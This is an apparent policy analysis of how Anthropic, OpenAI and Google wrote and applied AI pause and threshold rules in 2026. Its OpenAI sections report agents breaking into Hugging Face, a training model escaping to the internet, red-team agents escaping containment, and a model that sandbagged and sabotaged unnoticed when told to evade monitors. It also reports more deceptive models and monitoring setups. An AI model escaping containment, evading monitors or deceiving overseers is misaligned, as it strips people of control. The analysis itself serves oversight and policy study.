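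That works well for developing security measures or tests, but less well for a promise to stop, because the company will most want to revise that promise when it is about to take effect.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language and the pause clause.

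Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. The level of danger depends on every developer, so if one paused and the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

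Version 3.0 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and moved some earlier requirements, such as protecting weights against state hackers, into the recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with modest ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

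Anthropic also argued that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the top level of weight security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Version 3.0 still contained two promises to delay. Both concerned "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams:

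- Anthropic in the lead: if the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- Careful competitors: if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

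Anthropic made a third, weaker promise to put significant effort into matching a competitor's safeguard if it was clearly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything.

Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to know whether these situations applied. Because both promises to delay require strong evidence about competitors, the company can carry on when it is unsure. With Claude Opus 4 in 2025, by contrast, it added safeguards because it was unsure.

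### The argument over version 3.0

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, was most concerned about how the old promise affected people inside the company. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required safeguards against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build those within two years without pausing, perhaps for a long time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

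Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by one company would convince anyone. A company loses the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can show others that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that period, governments would probably think it was raising a false alarm, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He accepted that pausing alone might someday be right. But he did not think anyone could describe the right circumstances well enough to promise such a pause in advance, because those circumstances would depend on the politics of the time and on which evidence people found persuasive.

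His third argument was about motivation. ASL-3 had been hard but achievable, and the company had worked intensively towards it. ASL-4 seemed so remote that staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed that the old policy was unworkable but objected that Anthropic had let people believe in it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some had said the company was ready to pause if it could not stop state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had told one critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

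Habryka argued that Anthropic had benefited greatly from these assurances, which made it more acceptable to work there and quietened its critics. He thought the company should therefore answer for breaking a promise, even if breaking it was the right decision. Another critic said that many people had relied on the promise, including when they chose their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this.

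Hubinger replied that he had said what the policy's limits were, not that they would never change. The policy's text supports him, since it included a procedure for changing the policy. But people who asked when Anthropic would pause wanted to know what it would do, and a full answer would have mentioned that the company might rewrite the rule first. thezvi identified another change that the old text did not prepare readers for. The old exception applied only if a rival was crossing a threshold without proper safeguards, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to cross one first.

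Some people outside the company welcomed the rewrite. The researcher known as davidad said that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed, and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to call its added risk small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

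They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to high risk may attract very little of the public scrutiny that comes with breaking a promise to pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without copying Anthropic's new Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have made more promises on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if only regulation could solve the collective action problem, they thought Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

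Later events partly support Karnofsky. Anthropic would have found it much harder to announce in November 2026 that it had met its AI-research threshold if the announcement had obliged it to stop training. But the pause clause was already gone in August, when the company's public report made the threshold look further away than its private figures did, so removing the clause had not removed every reason to play down how close the threshold was.

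### When stopping alone helps

Much of this disagreement is about what happens when one company stops and another does not. Suppose developers A and B are both building dangerous models. The table gives invented chances of catastrophe in two situations. In the first, B is far behind A. In the second, B is level with A and less careful. The last column shows how B would rank the outcomes in the second situation, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

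| | Risk if B is far behind | Risk if B is level and less careful | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 6% | 8% | 2 |
| Only A stops | 2% | 9% | 4 |
| Only B stops | 5% | 6% | 1 |
| Both stop | 1% | 1% | 3 |

If B is far behind, A cuts the risk from 6% to 2% by stopping alone. The benefit lasts until B catches up, and A can spend that time on its safeguards. If B is level with A, stopping alone raises the risk from 8% to 9%, because A's customers and researchers may move to B, which then advances faster with weaker protections. Anthropic rewrote its policy with this second situation in mind, but retained a promise to delay in the first.

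The risk is 9% only if B ignores A's pause. But the pause might alarm a government enough to stop B as well, which would lower the risk to 1%. If the chance of this is *p*, the expected risk in percentage points is 9 − 8*p*, which is less than 8 when *p* is above 12.5%. Williams and Freund thought a pause would be a credible warning that could lead others to act, while Karnofsky expected people to dismiss it. With these numbers, the two sides could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to stop, if one put *p* at 20% and the other at 5%.

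Under a conditional promise, A instead announces that it will stop if B does, and will start again if B starts. B would most like A to stop alone, but A has ruled that out. Of the two outcomes left, B prefers both stopping (ranked 3) to both continuing (ranked 2), so it stops.

For this to work, A has to be able to see whether B has stopped. If B could train in secret for six months, it would get most of the benefit of A stopping alone. A also has to be able to restart quickly, or B will not worry about its threat to do so. And B has to prefer a joint stop to a race. Karnofsky doubted that all of Anthropic's competitors had this preference, because some of those close behind would treat any slowdown as a chance to catch up. If B would rather race, no promise from A will change that, and only a government could make B stop.

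The promise also has to specify whose behaviour counts. The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticised a June 2026 pledge under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A single holdout would release Anthropic from it. A stronger promise would name the few developers close enough to the frontier to matter and specify what evidence would show that they had stopped.

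### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit for all developers. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that AI might speed up the improvement of training methods as early as 2027 and that monitoring might not keep up. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wanted an industry standard that set a first limit on development and the milestones developers must reach before exceeding it.

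A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI had recently paused some of its own training without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage.

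It favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

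A developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining with little compute, long before it could give a model a realistic hacking test, so it could stop a training run before the model passed the limit. OpenAI published its own figures so that others could compare theirs.

The comparison takes some care because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 1 in 2³⁰⁰. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second divides it into 150, their perplexities are 2³, or 8, and 2², or 4. The second model would look much better although both predicted the text equally well. Developers can avoid this by agreeing on a passage and measuring the result per character.

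Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long software projects without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and they could still build more dangerous models.

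Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. Companies that cheat on tests usually want a model to look better, but here they would want it to look worse. For example, a developer near the limit could leave some kinds of text out of training so that the model predicted the test passage badly but was just as good at everything else.

These are strong reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests. Developers could use it as an early warning of when to test a model more closely, much as Anthropic used effective compute in its first policy.

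The proposal is unfinished as a stopping rule. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. OpenAI also did not say who would declare that a company had reached it. Six companies signed an earlier agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September. Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust claims. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses this risk.

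### A law that could block training

Legislation would solve the enforcement problem, and Anthropic had been moving towards it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that the whole industry should slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

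Amodei published a second part on 30 November, with five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
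- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later frontier models.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent a runaway loop in which each model builds the next without people taking part. Companies could still use the new model for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Suppose a model could build its successor in 30 days, but nobody could start building it until the wait was over. A company would get through 12 generations of models a year with no wait, about four with a 60-day wait, and about three with a 90-day wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails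 in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Even that would reduce the number to about eight.

If building a successor took a year, a 90-day wait would only stretch it to 15 months. The rule therefore slows development proportionally much more when progress is dangerously fast than at an ordinary pace. The effect would be smaller in practice, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole, a point techtrenches.dev made about Anthropic's own wait, in which the company decides which work counts as safety.

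A law of this kind would deal with both situations in the payoff table. It would stop evenly matched American developers at the same time, so that none gained by continuing. Amodei would combine it with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, to keep Chinese developers far enough behind that an American slowdown still lowered the risk. But the proposal would have an agency set the thresholds, and the essay gives no suggested values.

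Critics disagreed about whether Amodei's plan went far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported much of the plan but doubted that required reports and audits would restrain a company determined to get around them. thezvi also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part.

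Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a stopping rule too, but it does not specify what evidence would lead the company to that belief, so outsiders could not tell when the rule should have taken effect.

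## What developers did when thresholds were reached in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its policy for the first time. By the end of November, it had twice stopped training its most capable models and cancelled a launch. By then, Anthropic had also postponed training its next model. Only OpenAI's tighter controls on its Astra model followed directly from a capability threshold.

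### The Astra case

On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra, a then unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced this the next day. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level lower.

OpenAI set stricter security requirements for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused only the internal work that did not meet them. Automated monitors began to check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

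Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider stop, in which the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and still had its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI cited the doubt about Astra and the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

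The doubt about Astra may have had little to do with the two-week pause. The Free Press Journal placed the pause in August, when OpenAI announced it. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, and OpenAI wrote in September that the pause came after the break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. If Condon is right, the pause began before OpenAI had any test results suggesting that Astra might be at the Critical level.

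On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra but still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after announcing its doubts.

### The evidence that Astra was at Critical

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it may have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra did much better than Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

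Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

This evidence is strong but narrower than the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge that a model able to do this to one browser and one operating system could do it widely. That seems reasonable, since attackers who can break into common software can reach many organisations through it. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, although announcing that a model has reached the top threshold also advertises the model's strength.

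### The safeguards and how well they worked

OpenAI had to guard against misuse by customers and, before it resumed training, against unauthorized actions by Astra itself.

For the training systems, it put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, separated riskier work from the internet, and designed the controls so that no single failure could let a model out. It also required more evidence throughout training that its most capable models were aligned, meaning they behaved as intended and accepted human oversight.

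OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the break-in, its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This stopping rule is stricter than the one in OpenAI's policy because it sets a deadline and requires a pause in cases of doubt.

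OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI also reported great expense and delays to its research, and on 18 August it still had a significant number of jobs on hold. The safeguards sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and at launch only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

The table gives the main results that OpenAI published before and at the release, including those in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

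| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests written to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems when given a very hard or impossible task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, reviews of past conversations and limits on who can use the strongest features.

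OpenAI modelled the break-in test on the Hugging Face incident, and Sol took it without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Astra's clean record is encouraging, but even 100 tests without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3%, which would matter to a company that runs thousands of agents. It is also easier to train a model to avoid a known failure than one that hasn't been discovered yet.

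The drop in flags is harder to interpret because the same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written chain of thought, which some of the monitors read. Flags may have halved because Astra misbehaved half as often, or partly because it left fewer signs. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors.

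OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. That is a fair defence of the release, but the model that reached OpenAI's top threshold was still harder for its monitors to read than its predecessor, so OpenAI had to rely more on the model's good behaviour.

### What the written policy contributed

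The policy gave OpenAI a reason to act on Astra before the model had harmed anyone. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without a threshold, the manager of the release could have asked why Astra's high test scores should delay anything. Because the policy already called for safeguards during development at this level of ability, OpenAI's staff had to ask whether Astra had reached it, and they could not put off the security work until launch.

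After the break-in, OpenAI began to monitor all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. After 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra. The finding about Critical led to these additions, but most of the other changes would probably have happened anyway.

The policy was much less useful for deciding how to respond. It called for a halt without specifying the safeguards that would end it, so nobody reading it in July could have told whether a halt would last weeks or years. In August 2026 the company therefore had to write the requirements, build the safeguards and judge whether they were good enough, all within a few weeks and while a valuable model was on hold.

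It is also hard to say whether OpenAI followed the policy exactly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI let Astra work continue if it met the new controls. The company could answer that in August it only suspected Astra was at Critical, and that by 1 September, when it was sure, it had specified the safeguards and put them in place. That answer probably satisfies the framework's wording, but it also means OpenAI never had to halt everything at the one threshold where its policy called for it.

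The break-in exposed a larger gap, because OpenAI could have followed its policy fully and still had this accident. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, was not involved, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on something below that top threshold. For a model at High, the policy requires safeguards against the model's own actions before large-scale internal deployment. The break-in happened in a test, which a company may run long before such deployment.

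OpenAI came close to saying that its framework was not enough when it called on 18 August for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. The accident seems to have done more than the threshold to persuade the company to change how it trains models. A policy drafted after July 2026 would need to cover a model from its first training run and require some safeguards for any model that can act on the internet, even one that has not reached a threshold.

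### The halt in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, a model in training got past the company's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to halt all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon reports that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer.

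OpenAI said it paused because its safety case had failed. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case that had allowed training to go ahead.

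This worked better as a trigger than a capability threshold would have. The safety case had stated an assumption that was false, so nobody had to decide whether the model had become more dangerous or argue about the meaning of "significantly". A developer can add this kind of trigger to any policy by listing the assumptions behind each safety case and promising to stop when one of them fails.

The incident also casts doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had judged for itself that its new safeguards were ready, and just over three weeks later a model got through them. During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. Staff then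 fixed the weaknesses. If OpenAI had run a test this thorough before 28 August, it might have found the September gap before a model got through it.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, except for the model that had reached the internet, which it abandoned. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a count from the incident on 20 September. The wider halt lasted about six days, counting from 25 September.

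OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to use. In October, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

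By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without any live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A model now needs to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

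In September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model had been more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

OpenAI's policy has no threshold for deceptiveness. Its three tracked areas concern what a model can do, and a model can become more deceptive without getting better at hacking or biology. The policy does call for safeguards against a model's own actions, and deception weakens those safeguards, so an employee could have used the text to object, but only through several steps of argument. The objection would have been more direct under a rule that barred the release of any model that did worse than its predecessor on a fixed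 set of alignment tests.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also taken a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was also pausing. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

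Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed some launches and the full internal deployment of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller-scale research continued.

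Anthropic had determined on 10 November that it had met its AI-research threshold, but its policy did not force the delay. The policy's safeguards for that threshold do not include a pause, and in February Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause. It kept a promise to delay if it had a clear lead over its competitors, but Amodei writes in his essay that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is doubtful that the promise applied.

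Amodei did not present the delay as a response to the threshold either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay, in which Amodei attributed it to a higher standard that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require. He wrote that the company had acted "proactively" and not because of an incident.

Still, faster AI research probably led to the threshold finding and also made the delay seem worthwhile. It makes both weak security and poor alignment more dangerous, and Anthropic is using the delay to work on both. But Anthropic appears to have chosen the delay without being obliged to.

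ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That promise relies on Anthropic's own judgement. An employee who thought in January that the weights were still too easy to steal could say so, but could not point to a clause that Anthropic would break by starting the training.

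Outsiders also found it hard to tell how much Anthropic was giving up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. The transfer of more than 100 people is hard to explain as ordinary scheduling. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-week delay equals about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, although the company will lose less than that because its smaller-scale research continues.

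Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the fear that any company that slows down will lose its funding.

### The 14-day rule

Under Anthropic's experimental waiting period, for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has established that internal use is safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei described the rule as a first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI. The wait also gives researchers time to study the new model.

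The main advantage of this rule is that nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so managers cannot avoid the wait by questioning the tests. Someone still has to know when training ended and decide whether the model advances the frontier, but that is far easier than measuring the pace of AI progress.

Two weeks is short for the purpose, though. OpenAI needed 25 days after its first announcement about Astra to conclude firmly that the model was at Critical, and METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. The wait could end before anyone had established how dangerous a model was. Anthropic could fix this by making 14 days the minimum and extending the wait until the tests were complete.

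### The stops compared

The table lists the stops from July 2026 onwards. OpenAI gave overlapping reasons for its summer pauses, so the first three rows should not be read as entirely separate decisions.

| Stop | Trigger | Did the policy require it? | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week pause | The Hugging Face break-in; OpenAI also cited the doubt about Astra | Probably not, if it began in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
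| OpenAI, Astra | Tests could not rule out the Critical threshold | Yes in substance, though the policy did not specify the safeguards | Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements; parts of its development and release | From 7 August; release on 3 September | Work resumed as it met the requirements; OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| OpenAI, largest training run | The break-in and the doubt about Astra | Partly, because Critical requires safeguards during development | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
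| OpenAI, September halt | A model in training reached the internet, so an assumption in the safety case was false | Not because of any new threshold | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Repairs and attempts by AI agents to break out; one model never resumed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Reportedly, more deception in tests | No threshold covered it | Release | Still an example of a held-back model on 18 November | No release by then |
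| Anthropic, pretraining delay | A higher standard for security and alignment | No | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Due to end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| Anthropic, 14-day rule | The end of training for any model that advances the frontier | No, it is a voluntary trial | Use of the new model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days for each model | The period runs out |

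## Deciding, checking and amending

A threshold takes effect only when someone at the company declares that a model has reached it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision, alone or with one colleague.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment may go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. The officer is an employee, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who therefore helped lead the research he was checking.

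The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, so Anthropic's add little danger. It makes sense to require their approval too for that argument, because any company can use it at any time. But the chief executive and the officer approve the reasoning, so they can avoid the vote by approving a report that rates the risk as low.

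Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, gave the Trust the power to order an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. It also requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. The Trust still can't veto an ordinary release, but the directors it chose have reason to take its questions seriously.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which under the framework does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership picks the chair and appoints members for one-year terms, so it could quietly drop a member who kept recommending delay.

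OpenAI's board has a clearer power than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. If a model has already been released, the board would have to act quickly, because it cannot undo what users do with the model before the release is withdrawn. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. The framework has the group review every deployment in scope, so "may" is either loose wording or a weaker rule.

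Google has published the least about who decides. Its February 2025 framework gave examples of the bodies that would approve a response to a dangerous model, including a Google DeepMind council on AGI safety. The April 2026 version has a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, found that it leaves out who makes which decision, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

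| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | In-house experts | Technical staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Teams across the company |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A governance body |
| Who can overrule them | Board and Trust must both approve if the case depends heavily on marginal risk | The board | Not stated |
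| When outsiders take part | Required in some cases, or if the Trust asks | When OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | "As needed" |

### OpenAI's preparedness team

All of these people depend on whoever runs the tests. In its first framework, OpenAI gave that job to a Preparedness team, which would also do research and forecasting and report regularly to the advisory group.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The company was reportedly streamlining before selling shares. An OpenAI spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two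 accounts describe much the same arrangement but differ over whether it still amounts to a team.

Constantin thought the important change was that no single team now had the whole picture. That could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which took both hacking skill and a readiness to ignore limits. Only the first clearly falls under one of the three subjects. Under the new arrangement, Jain is presumably the one who has to put the evidence together.

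OpenAI still caught the next problem after the reorganisation. By 7 August, about a week after the reported change, it had determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. But that question concerned only cyberattacks, and a divided team should be best at handling questions about a single type of risk.

Whichever account is right, OpenAI did not need to amend its 2025 framework. The framework assigns the team no tasks, so the company could have dissolved the team entirely without violating it. A policy could prevent this by requiring board approval before management breaks up the group that does the testing.

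### Rules for outside review

Only Anthropic has written detailed rules for outside review. They require a full review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that the second condition applies.

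The first condition has a gap, because read literally it lets Anthropic meet the AI-research threshold without having any model that triggers the review. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses that threshold, but the company's November 2026 finding was based on its overall pace and on future models, not on any model it already had. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic could still commission a review of it, and if it didn't, the Trust could insist on one.

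Anthropic chooses the reviewer, subject to the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out organisations whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. This last requirement is hard to meet because the field is small and the companies control access to the models.

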